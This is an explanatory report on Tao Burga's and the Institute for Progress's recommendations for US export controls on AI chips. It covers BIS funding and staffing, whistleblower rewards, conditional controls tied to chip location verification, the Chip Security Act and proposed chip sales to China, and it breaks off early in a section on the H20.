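# Tao Burga's recommendations on US export controls for AI chips

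## Background: Burga's work and how US chip controls operate

Tao Burga is a Technology Fellow at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. He has written proposals, alone and with colleagues, on how the United States should control exports of AI chips, the data-centre processors on which companies train and run AI models. He studied behavioural decision sciences at Brown University. Before his present post, he forecast the effects of advanced AI on society at New York University. He also worked on compute policy, the rules for the processing capacity available to AI developers, as a fellow at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). IFP lists his subjects as AI policy, export controls and innovation in AI security.

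### Burga's texts on export controls

The series begins with *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a working paper that Tim Fist, Burga and Vivek Chilukuri wrote for the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. CNAS (2024) published it on 11 December 2024, while Burga was an IAPS fellow. It covers hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features in a chip that help to check or limit its use after the sale. The three authors wanted public money for research on these features, and they wanted the Commerce Department to use conditional export licensing to give chip firms a commercial reason to develop them. Burga later worked out this idea on his own.

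On 17 March 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP) published *An Action Plan for American Leadership in AI*, with twelve recommendations for the AI Action Plan that the White House was then preparing. IFP lists the document among Burga's texts. In *The H20 Problem*, published on 15 April, IFP recommended that the government immediately block shipments of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for China to stay under the export limits. It also recommended extending the controls to chips suited to inference, the running of a trained model.

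*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, the only text that Burga wrote alone, proposes rules that restrict a chip less if it has features that make smuggling or misuse harder. It is a chapter of the *Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook*, which IFP published with three other organisations. The chapter is undated, but Burga wrote it no earlier than mid-January 2025, because it includes draft amendments to a rule from that month. It was out by 9 May 2025, when the Washington Examiner published an article on the volume, *A Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook for the US*. The launch event, which the Foundation for American Innovation co-hosted, came later, on 17 June.

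The series ends with two longer reports on chip sales to China, both by Georgia Adamson, Saif Khan, Burga and Fist. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 25 October 2025) examines the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's newest chip at the time. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 7 December 2025) examines the older H200 and H100.

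### How a control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Burga describes it as chronically underfunded and understaffed. BIS stated that the purpose of its October 2023 chip rule was to restrict China's ability to obtain critical technologies for modernising its military. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Adamson and colleagues quote, describes denying advanced compute to foreign adversaries as a matter of "both geostrategic competition and national security".

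An exporter starts with the chip's speed, which US rules measure as total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The A100, Nvidia's previous flagship, has a TPP of about 5,000. The formula includes bit length because a chip can perform more operations per second on shorter numbers, so counting operations alone would make a chip that works with 4-bit numbers look far stronger than it is.

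The main control covers a data-centre chip if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a buyer could match one forbidden chip by wiring together several small ones that each stay under 4,800. The H100's TPP is almost ten times the 1,600 threshold. The H20 has a TPP of under 2,500, spread over a large piece of silicon, so it met neither condition. A chart in Burga's paper also shows a middle band of chips that an exporter may ship without a regular licence after notifying BIS and getting its approval.

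TPP does not account for memory. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, usually limits inference. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but Khan and colleagues put its memory bandwidth 40% higher. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP but is 20% faster at inference, according to the Institute for Progress. A TPP threshold is therefore a better guide to a chip's value for training than for inference.

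If a chip is above a threshold, whether its sale needs a licence depends on the destination and the buyer. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. Group D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong. Groups D:1 and D:4 contain countries that raise concerns about national security and missile proliferation. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that advanced chips also need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the subsidiary is. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), an 18-month gap in enforcement may have let Chinese firms buy through subsidiaries without a licence, though Trump officials disputed that there was a gap.

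BIS can still approve a sale that requires a licence, as it did with limited quantities of the H20. The applicant has to state the shipment's total TPP and attach a purchase order, and BIS generally limits the licence to the quantity on that order, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company without writing a general rule, by notifying it in an "is informed" letter that a particular export needs a licence. Nvidia received one of these letters for the H20.

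Some sales that would otherwise need a licence qualify for an exception. Under the Notified Advanced Computing exception, the exporter notifies BIS of each shipment and waits for its approval. Burga reports that both sides find this process cumbersome. The Low Processing Performance (LPP) exception of January 2025 let a firm in a middle-tier country receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, equivalent to about 1,700 H100 chips at 15,800 TPP each. The limit applied to each firm, and there was no ceiling for the country as a whole.

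The exporter must also check the buyer, a duty known as "Know Your Customer". It has to establish who will receive the chips and what they will do with them, and stop the sale if the answers raise red flags. Much of the system depends on these checks, because BIS sees only the transactions that someone reports or that its own investigators find.

### Controls on an item and on its end use

The thresholds above are item controls, which apply to a chip because of what it is, whatever the buyer intends. An end-use control applies because of what the exporter knows about how the chip will be used, and it can cover goods below every performance threshold. The October 2022 rule included an end-use control for supercomputers. According to KPMG, the rule defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops (100 thousand trillion operations a second) at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit,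 within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). *The H20 Problem* relied on the distinction between item and end-use controls. Item controls did not restrict the H20, but the institute argued that BIS could already block the shipments under section 744.23 of the regulations, which covers supercomputer end uses.

For years, neither kind of control covered renting chips over the internet. According to the law firm Wiley Rein in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. A Chinese company that could not import certain chips could therefore rent them in a data centre abroad.

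BIS narrowed this opening in November 2026 with a new end-use control. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that capacity across linked data centres counts towards the total, and that the control also covers a later change of use by someone who had no part in the original sale. The firm thinks some of the agency's statements about the legal status of earlier remote-access arrangements are contestable, and the opinions of 2009 and 2014 suggest why.

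### The rules from October 2022 to January 2025

BIS issued the first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. They covered China and a few other countries under arms embargoes. The original rules defined controlled chips partly by how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its flagship chips with slower links, which it could legally sell to China.

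The October 2023 rule closed that route. BIS dropped the link-speed criterion and replaced the four-part definition in entry 3A090 of the control list with two simpler paragraphs (Federal Register, 2023). These contain the TPP and density thresholds still in use. BIS also extended the licence requirement to countries in groups D:1 and D:4, partly because chips could reach China through them.

In December 2024, BIS added a third paragraph to the same entry to cover high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged beside the processor. Until then, Chinese chip designers could buy this memory abroad even when they could not buy finished chips. Adamson and colleagues count the memory among the main bottlenecks in China's own chip production.

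The US issued two more rules in January 2025. The AI diffusion framework, published on 15 January (Federal Register, 2025), sorted countries into three tiers and, by Burga's count, restricted all but 18 of them in some way. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. The second rule, of 16 January, created a presumption that certain advanced logic chips are controlled data-centre chips, and set out how the factories that make and package them can show otherwise. The aim was to stop designers from ordering restricted chips under harmless descriptions.

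### The rules in December 2026

The current rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded most of the diffusion framework, restored the licence requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. Sales in those five countries to companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports them. Data centres that already provide significant compute to Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The US has loosened its controls on direct sales to China, reopening a licensing route for the H200 in January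 2026, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The November rule is interim, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

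## Money, staff and informants for the export-control agency

In Recommendation 12 of its March 2025 response to the White House, the Institute for Progress said the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was underfunded, understaffed and dependent on outdated technology, and blamed this for smuggling networks that had grown "virtually unchecked". The institute wanted Congress to grant the extra $32 million that BIS had requested for fiscal 2025. It also proposed charging fees on some licence applications, creating a fund to reward whistleblowers, and letting private individuals sue violators.

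To support the diagnosis, IFP wrote that the $32 million would buy a quarter of one F-35 fighter and that BIS's whole budget is less than 1% of Customs and Border Protection's. These comparisons show that the sum is small by federal standards, but they give little idea of how much an export-control agency needs. IFP also wrote that a single shipment of smuggled AI chips was worth almost double BIS's budget for export enforcement, but it gave no dollar value. The enforcement budget was $86.0 million in fiscal 2024, according to BIS's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*, so the shipment would have been worth nearly $172 million. If IFP counted only the $54.7 million that BIS classes as defence-related, the figure would be nearly $110 million.

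Either value is plausible. CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, a commentary from another Washington think tank, cites press reports of at least eight smuggling networks, each with transactions worth more than $100 million. But any customs service polices goods worth far more than its own budget, so comparing these transactions with BIS's budget gives better evidence of the smugglers' resources than of a shortage at BIS.

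### What the staffing figures show

BIS grew from 403 funded positions in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. The agency's appropriations rose by $97 million over the same years, an increase of 104%, or 52% after inflation. A sceptic can fairly point out that the smuggling networks developed even though Congress had already doubled the agency's money.

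Much of that growth had nothing to do with chip exports. Of the 182 new positions, 104 went to an office that screens foreign technology in American supply chains, such as Chinese software in connected cars. Some of the new money paid for the response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. IFP's complaint best fits the division that writes export rules and reviews licence applications. That division had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while its applications rose from 24,782 in 2013 to 37,943 in 2023, or from about 114 per position to about 174.

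GAO's figures on enforcement are more ambiguous. Enforcement positions rose by 44%, from 171 to 247. End-use checks, in which officials verify that a foreign buyer is reliable and uses the goods as promised, rose by 46%, so the number of checks per position stayed at about six. But a count of completed checks does not show how many suspicious buyers officials never visited.

BIS's caseload figures suggest a shortage of agents. The agency reported 23 cases per field agent (26 in another passage of the same request), against 6 to 10 for agents at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations who do similar work. It wanted 193 more agents to bring its average down to that range. Since it had about 150 investigators, the average would fall to about ten, and only if the new agents opened no additional cases. Abroad, BIS had 12 export control officers in ten cities, one more officer than a Senate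 committee had counted in December 2024. The cities included Singapore but none in Malaysia, although IFP names both countries as suspected routes for chips into China.

Defenders of a larger budget can reply that the number and value of controlled chips grew faster than the agency, which is probably true since the first broad chip controls of October 2022. In *The H20 Problem*, IFP put the AI infrastructure spending of the four largest cloud companies at $230 billion in 2024 and a planned $320 billion in 2025, while BIS's appropriation was $191 million in both years. Most of that equipment never needs an export licence, so the spending is only a rough proxy. GAO's workload data show that licence applications of all kinds rose by 53%, almost exactly as fast as funding after inflation. However, the data don't cover the number or value of controlled chips, and an application for ten chips counts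 the same as one for ten thousand.

### What money would not fix

GAO also asked BIS how it decides how many people it needs, and got no clear answer. BIS last made a bureau-wide workforce plan in 2016 and stopped mentioning it in budget requests after fiscal 2017. Officials told GAO that "volatility in the fiscal environment" discouraged them from forecasting beyond the next annual request. BIS did share a workload assessment from March 2024, but not the model behind its numbers. Without a long-term plan, it is hard to judge whether $32 million was too little or too much. GAO recommended that BIS make one, and the Commerce Department agreed.

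GAO found some faults in how BIS works with other departments. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State also review licence applications, but BIS keeps relevant documents in several systems, and only a few of the reviewers have access to its classified archive of reports on foreign buyers. Some reviewers recommended denial only to trigger the dispute process, which would let them see more of the file. Defense officials also said BIS had removed agreed conditions from seven licences without consulting them. BIS acknowledged five of these cases and said the conditions were redundant or did not apply.

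IFP's remark about outdated technology covers part of this, and BIS requested $3.5 million in fiscal 2025 to begin modernising its systems. The missing consultation is a procedural problem that an agency with twice the staff could also have. In his CSIS commentary, Gregory Allen likewise asks for skilled staff, data tools and help from the intelligence agencies as well as money.

### What Congress has paid since

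Congress never granted the $32 million. On 15 March 2025, the date of IFP's response to the government (IFP, 2025), President Trump signed a stopgap law that kept BIS's funding at its 2024 level for all of fiscal 2025. Later funding requests were far larger.

| Fiscal year | Request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about $223 million | $191 million enacted |
| 2026 | $303 million | $235 million enacted |
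| 2027 | $450 million | House committee approved $450 million in May 2026 |

For fiscal 2026, the House bill matched the request, according to Axios' *House GOP releases Commerce Justice Science bill* (2025). The Senate committee proposed only $211 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). The final amount was $235 million, according to Torres Trade Law's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). That is $12 million more than BIS would have had with the increase IFP supported.

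The 2027 request would pay for 1,077 positions, including about 290 more enforcement agents, and for 40 more officers abroad. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026) reports that the committee approved the bill 32 to 28 on 13 May. No later step is recorded. The House had also backed the full request a year earlier, but BIS ended up with $68 million less than requested.

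Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the House in April 2026 that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, 2026). He requested nearly $152 million for 290 agents and 23 support specialists, or about $485,000 per position. Since 2012, BIS has averaged over $3.3 million in penalties per agent per year, several times that cost. But a few very large cases can dominate such an average. The Chinese telecoms company ZTE alone accounted for $1.19 billion in 2018, and the disk-drive maker Seagate for $300 million in 2023. In the last fiscal year before the 2026 request, civil penalties and criminal fines totaled about $11.5 million, or roughly $77,000 per investigator. Fines may cover the cost of the new agents over a decade, but Congress should not expect them to do so every year.

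### Fees, rewards and private lawsuits

Under IFP's fee proposal, exporters would pay part of the cost of reviewing their own sales. Congress would first have to authorise the fees, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee had already recommended. IFP gave the example of a modest charge for the Notified Advanced Computing exception. If BIS charged per shipment, exporters would have a reason to send fewer, larger ones.

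To raise $32 million from the applications it processed in 2023, BIS would have had to charge an average of about $840 each. That is trivial for a chip company, since the H20 orders IFP described come to about $12,000 per chip. It would matter more to a small exporter of other goods, which is a reason to charge only some applicants, as IFP proposed. A weakness of relying on fees is that if BIS bans a category of sales outright, applications and revenue fall while the incentive to smuggle rises.

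The whistleblower fund would let BIS keep part of the penalties it collects and use the money to reward people whose tips expose large smuggling operations. IFP modeled it on the Investor Protection Fund of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of financial markets. Few enforcement agents can see inside a shell company, but a bookkeeper or freight agent may know exactly where the chips went. Rewards give such people a reason to talk, which makes every additional accomplice a risk to the smuggler. BIS's appropriation already allowed awards to informers, and the fund would add a dedicated source of money for them.

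The U.S. Senate passed a version of this proposal, the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, on 20 May 2026. The bill would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fine the government collects. Foreigners could qualify, which matters because much of the smuggling happens abroad. The bill excludes federal employees acting within their duties, and compliance staff would generally have to report inside the company first and wait 120 days. A worker who suffers retaliation could sue for reinstatement and double back pay.

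Rewards would vary widely. On a fine as large as Seagate's, informants would share between $30 million and $90 million. If tips had led to all of the $6.5 million in civil penalties that BIS imposed in the year before its 2026 request, awards would have totalled between $650,000 and about $2 million. An informant who reported a foreign shell company would receive nothing if the company never paid its fine, however valuable the tip.

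The bill would also require staff that BIS may not have. BIS would have 60 days to judge whether a tip is credible, and would have to open a formal investigation if it is. The fund could help pay for this work, but it would start empty because its only income is fines from cases that depend on whistleblowers. Until the first fine arrives, BIS would have to use its ordinary budget. Any money left in the fund at the end of a year, after expenses and expected awards, would go to the Treasury. A whistleblower programme would therefore complement a larger appropriation but could not replace one, at least in its first years.

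The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a companion bill by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April 2026, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy (*Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). Neither version appears to have become law by early December. By then, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) lists the three, and the whistleblower bill is not among them.

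The Senate's text leaves out IFP's other idea for informants, the qui tam lawsuit, in which a private person sues a violator on the government's behalf and keeps part of the penalty. IFP's model was the False Claims Act, which allows these suits over fraud against the government. As with the whistleblower fund, the money comes from the violator, but the informant can go to court without waiting for an overworked agent to open a case.

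That independence also means a private suit could alert a network that BIS is quietly investigating. Congress would probably need to copy the False Claims Act's rule that a complaint stays sealed while the government decides whether to take over the case. The suits would work best against American distributors and server makers, which have assets within a US court's reach.

### A team to forecast which chips matter

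Extra agents cannot enforce rules that BIS has not yet written, so IFP proposed a technical team to tell policymakers which chips and models would matter before the rules fell behind. The proposal appears in Recommendation 8 of the March response and again in *The H20 Problem*, which argued that engineers in the industry had seen the importance of chips like the H20 almost a year earlier.

IFP wanted to place the team in the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The team would study unreleased models, foreign chip specifications and manufacturing capacity, and report on what they meant for national security. It would also advise on policy, including the technical thresholds in export controls. IFP chose NIST because it can hire flexibly, pays well by government standards and is trusted by industry.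 National security was not part of NIST's mission, so the Commerce Secretary or the National Security Council would have to give it that mission.

Companies might not trust an institute whose advice could close off their export markets, and might share less with it about unreleased products. Better forecasts would also not have prevented every failure that IFP lists. The government had already decided to control high-bandwidth memory, but its plans leaked nearly six months before the controls took effect, and Huawei stockpiled a year's supply, which a faster rule would have helped to prevent.

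In June 2025, Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it to evaluate American and foreign AI systems, with national security among its main concerns. This is close to the part of IFP's proposal that dealt with models, but his announcement did not give the centre a role in setting chip thresholds. In the 2026 request, BIS asked for $6 million for 19 technical specialists of its own, mainly to support investigations by determining whether particular goods needed a licence and testifying in criminal cases.

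## Conditional export controls and the AI diffusion framework

Burga's conditional export controls would reward chip makers for making their chips more secure. This would shift to them some of the work of tracking chips after sale, which no export-control agency can do for every chip, even with ample funding. He drafted the proposal as an amendment to the January 2025 AI diffusion framework, which the Trump administration abandoned within four months.

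### The gap in the second tier

The framework placed 18 close allies in its first tier, where exports faced the fewest restrictions. The third tier, with full restrictions, contained China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes. All remaining countries fell into the second tier, where exporters generally needed a licence or an exception. Burga noted that some of these countries, including partners such as Poland and Colombia, had faced no chip restrictions before.

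Burga expected the LPP exception to be the weakest part of the system. Each firm could receive 1,700 H100s a year, which he estimated were worth $42.5 million, or $25,000 apiece. A smuggler can register a shell company online within hours or days for as little as a few thousand dollars. The exception had no country-wide limit, so each new company could have imported another 1,700 chips. Sixty companies could have imported 102,000 H100-equivalents a year, worth about $2.55 billion. Registering them at $5,000 each would have cost $300,000, or about 0.01% of the value of the chips.

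These figures show what the rule would have permitted. Nobody used the exception this way on any scale, because the framework, which exporters would have had to comply with from 15 May 2025, never came into force. A smuggler would also have needed distributors willing to sell to sixty unknown firms.

Still, the sums are realistic. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Diversion to China is indisputable but its volume is unknown, according to *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence" of smuggling to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. On 3 December 2026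 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed it was happening, as Mollman reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

### A lower cap, and a certificate that restores the higher one

Burga's amendment would first lower the yearly cap per firm from 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) to 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s). The lower cap would apply in country groups D:1 and D:4 and in India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand. He added those six because modelling suggested they might be hotspots for diversion, and he left out Taiwan because it is a key ally. The cap would also cover firms elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of the listed countries, so a Malaysian group could not avoid it by registering a subsidiary in Poland.

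With the lower cap, sixty shell companies could import 12,000 chips a year, and a smuggler who wanted 102,000 would need 510 companies. Registering them would still cost only about $2.6 million, or 0.1% of the value of the chips. The cap would deter smugglers mainly by making them easier to detect, since each company would need its own orders, payments and deliveries. However, the exception's reporting threshold for a single shipment was also 200 H100s, so a company that stayed just under the cap would not trigger a report. Smugglers who could hide who owned their companies might move to second-tier countries outside the list, where the limit would remain 1,700. Burga wanted BIS to revise the list as location data showed where chips were disappearing.

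A firm in a listed country could still receive the full 1,700 if the chips had a "High Security" certificate. His draft rule sets these conditions:

| What the chip's features must do | Start after publication |
|---|---|
| Let the exporter and BIS verify regularly, for example monthly, that the chip has not moved to a barred destination | 60 days |
| Make the chip much less useful for prohibited purposes, especially training AI models with military uses | 10 months |
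| Resist tampering or reveal it, and be costly to bypass | No delay stated |

The draft joins the first two conditions with "and/or", so a chip could apparently qualify with location checks alone if they were hard to tamper with. The staggered dates reflect Burga's view that location checks can use functions already present on advanced chips, while other mechanisms may need years of research. But the tampering condition has no grace period, so a company that applied on day 60 would already need a location check that could withstand tampering by a determined owner.

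The chip maker would have to prove all this. Burga suggested that it hire independent evaluators, pay outsiders to find flaws, and release a new mechanism gradually to test it in real conditions. BIS, which lacks the staff to run such evaluations, would decide with help from the Defense Department and NIST. One approval would cover every identical chip, so the chip maker and BIS would avoid the shipment-by-shipment process of the Notified Advanced Computing exception.

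For the less familiar mechanisms, Burga preferred broad security goals to exact specifications, because BIS would struggle to specify technology that does not yet exist. Chip makers would therefore have to spend money on a feature before knowing whether BIS would accept it. They would also have to report any successful tampering immediately, and BIS could revoke the certificate. Revocation would end further sales under the higher cap, but chips already abroad would stay there.

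Burga argued that the plan carried little risk because it tightened the rule for ordinary chips without loosening it for any others. If a certified mechanism proved easy to defeat, a buyer would get the 1,700 chips a year that the existing exception already allowed. This reasoning does not apply to China or Russia, where any sale of certified chips would give buyers new access. He excluded both countries because any mechanism could be circumvented, especially by a motivated state.

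Burga cited the 2016 "encryption carve-out" as a precedent. BIS exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if the sender met strict encryption standards. The government later added a similar exemption to its arms-export rules, and all the major US cloud providers now offer services that meet the BIS standard. The case shows that companies will build to a security standard when doing so opens a market. It is weaker evidence that chip security will work, because the owner of encrypted data can keep the key from an adversary, whereas a smuggler has the chip itself.

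BIS had also moved closer to Burga's idea in January 2025. Its National Validated End User programme gave approved data-centre operators easier access to chips, but applicants had to be able to verify that the chips had not left their intended country. The rule listed location checks based on signal delay as one way to do this.

### How location verification works

A server at a known location sends a short signal, or "ping", to the chip. The chip returns a reply signed with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures the time for the round trip. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km, so the chip must be within about 1,000 km of the server. It is usually much closer, because cables do not run straight and network equipment adds delay.

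A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light does in the cable, so a delay can only make the chip look farther away than it is. Hong Kong, for example, is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. If the reply arrives in 10 milliseconds, the chip is not in Hong Kong. A slow reply is harder to interpret because network congestion could also cause the delay.

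Replies to several servers narrow the area where a chip could be. Burga put the precision at tens to hundreds of miles, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but may be too coarse near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a server there would need a reply in under two milliseconds to rule out a move across the border.

Burga's other mechanisms limit what a chip can do. Bandwidth limits slow the exchange of data between chips, which makes it harder to combine thousands of them to train a large model. Offline licensing makes a chip slow down or stop unless its owner regularly loads a new digital permit. Loading the permit does not require an internet connection.

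### Back doors, false alarms, readiness and evasion

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy opposes mandatory location checks, arguing that they would create vulnerabilities that could compromise the systems that use the chips. On the related worry about privacy, Burga replied that a ping reveals only a broad area and carries no user data. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* adds that a security module already built into the chip can sign the reply without exposing other information.

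These are good answers on privacy, but they do not settle the security question, because attackers can probe any software that responds to outside messages. The objection is stronger against offline licensing, since an attacker who took control of the permits could shut down a customer's data centre. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a former chip designer, told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, which would require much stronger protection than a ping does.

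False alarms are more likely to be an everyday problem. Chips stop responding because of power cuts, maintenance or time in storage. In his draft, Burga tells exporters to focus on avoiding the opposite error, in which a smuggled chip still appears to be in a permitted place. A test strict enough to do that will flag more innocent owners. If 1% of 100,000 chips missed a monthly check, investigators would have to account for 1,000 chips every month. CSET recommends physical inspections to follow up leads, and wants a single body to track where each chip should be, even after resale. It also suggests that an independent operator certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

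In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Two unnamed sources had earlier told Reuters that Alphabet tracks its own AI chips in a similar way, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

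Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool is better evidence than these private remarks. Introduced in 2025, it lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips, and it now covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the tool mandatory for "neoclouds" (firms that rent out AI chips) outside the US, as Stanciuc reported in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026). The records will support audits by BIS. Location reporting is therefore practical at a large scale when customers cooperate. However, most of these customers had chosen to use the tool, so its record is weak evidence of how it would perform against an owner who wanted to deceive it.

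Burga thought an owner could evade location checks by taking a chip offline or by faking its replies. Disconnecting a chip is fairly easy, but BIS would notice the missing replies and could then focus on those chips. Faking replies from thousands of chips would probably require extracting a separate secret key from each one, which he thought only a state-backed group with physical access might manage. CSET is more cautious. It expects ping-based checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, and it considers the price of the checks "feasible but non-trivial". But it also finds significant shortcomings that it says have received too little attention.

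Location checks have two inherent weaknesses. They do not disable a chip that has already reached China, so the buyer may be using it by the time BIS notices that it is not responding. They also do not detect a Chinese company that rents chips in a permitted country, since those chips could pass every check. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, cited reports that Chinese developers were doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Burga's certificate could also cover metering, which records how much a chip is used and might expose such customers, but metering is less mature than location checks.

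### The rescission

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the framework and would not enforce it in the meantime. It said the framework burdened American companies and harmed diplomatic relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Burga's chapter came out before this decision and does not discuss it.

The announcement removed the rule that Burga had proposed to amend and left controls looser than the version he had criticised. Exporters to the six countries he had named returned to the earlier rules, under which most sales needed no licence. Malaysian buyers now faced no yearly cap, so a certificate that raised the cap would have been useless to them. The October 2023 licence requirement still applied to countries in groups D:1 and D:4, and BIS could have offered easier terms for secure chips there only by writing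 a new rule. The abandoned framework had also included the National Validated End User programme, his closest precedent.

The November 2026 rule gives BIS a new way to apply the idea, because it requires licences in four of Burga's six countries. The rule exempts companies with US headquarters regardless of a chip's security features. BIS could add an exemption for certified chips, but this would loosen the current rule, whereas Burga's amendment would have tightened the old one. If the security mechanism failed, the US would be worse off than without the exemption, so BIS would need stronger proof that the mechanism works than Burga's original plan required.

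### Location checks as a mandate

Location verification still has political support. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the government explore it with industry to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. The recommendation set no deadline and did not offer chip makers the easier exports that Burga had proposed in return.

The Chip Security Act would go further by making security checks compulsory. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced it in the House on 15 May 2025, two days after the rescission announcement, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). It would also require chip makers to report possible diversion and the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. Burga had warned that blanket mandates could force companies to adopt immature technology,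 but he considered a mandate reasonable for location checks based on signal delay.

The requirement has become less specific over time. An August 2025 amendment text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) called for a mechanism "that permits location verification" within a year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a broader version in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to the bill tracker *HR-3447-119*. That version would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including periodic audits at the buyer's site, so a chip might comply without any location feature.

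Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a buyer could prepare for periodic audits and that a year is too long to wait. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the point about audits is sound, since an owner who knows the date can bring chips back or borrow replacements. There is also a case for the flexible wording. CSET recommends letting companies try different methods first, after which BIS could require whichever works best.

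Supporters say the bill would let American companies sell to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia without fear that the chips would end up in China. Burga's plan had the same aim, but he wrote the larger sales allowance into the rule. Under the bill, chip makers would have to comply whether or not BIS made exports easier.

Congress may soon pass the mandate as part of the annual defence bill. In June 2026 Huizenga offered a version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, that would begin with a government assessment of possible mechanisms. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). On 3 December Scott endorsed adding the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the defence bill, and Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed.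 Congress had not passed the combined bill by 5 December.

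## Chip sales to China and the security argument

Burga had left China out of his certificate scheme. He and his colleagues at IFP recommended against selling China the H20 and, later, the faster B30A and H200.

### The H20 and the supercomputer rule

The H20 is suited to inference because Nvidia gave it more memory bandwidth than the H100 (4.0 terabytes a second against 3.35). In *The H20 Problem*, Burga, Ritwik Gupta and Fist argued that inference had also become part of building models. Developers use it to generate training data and to run reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores.

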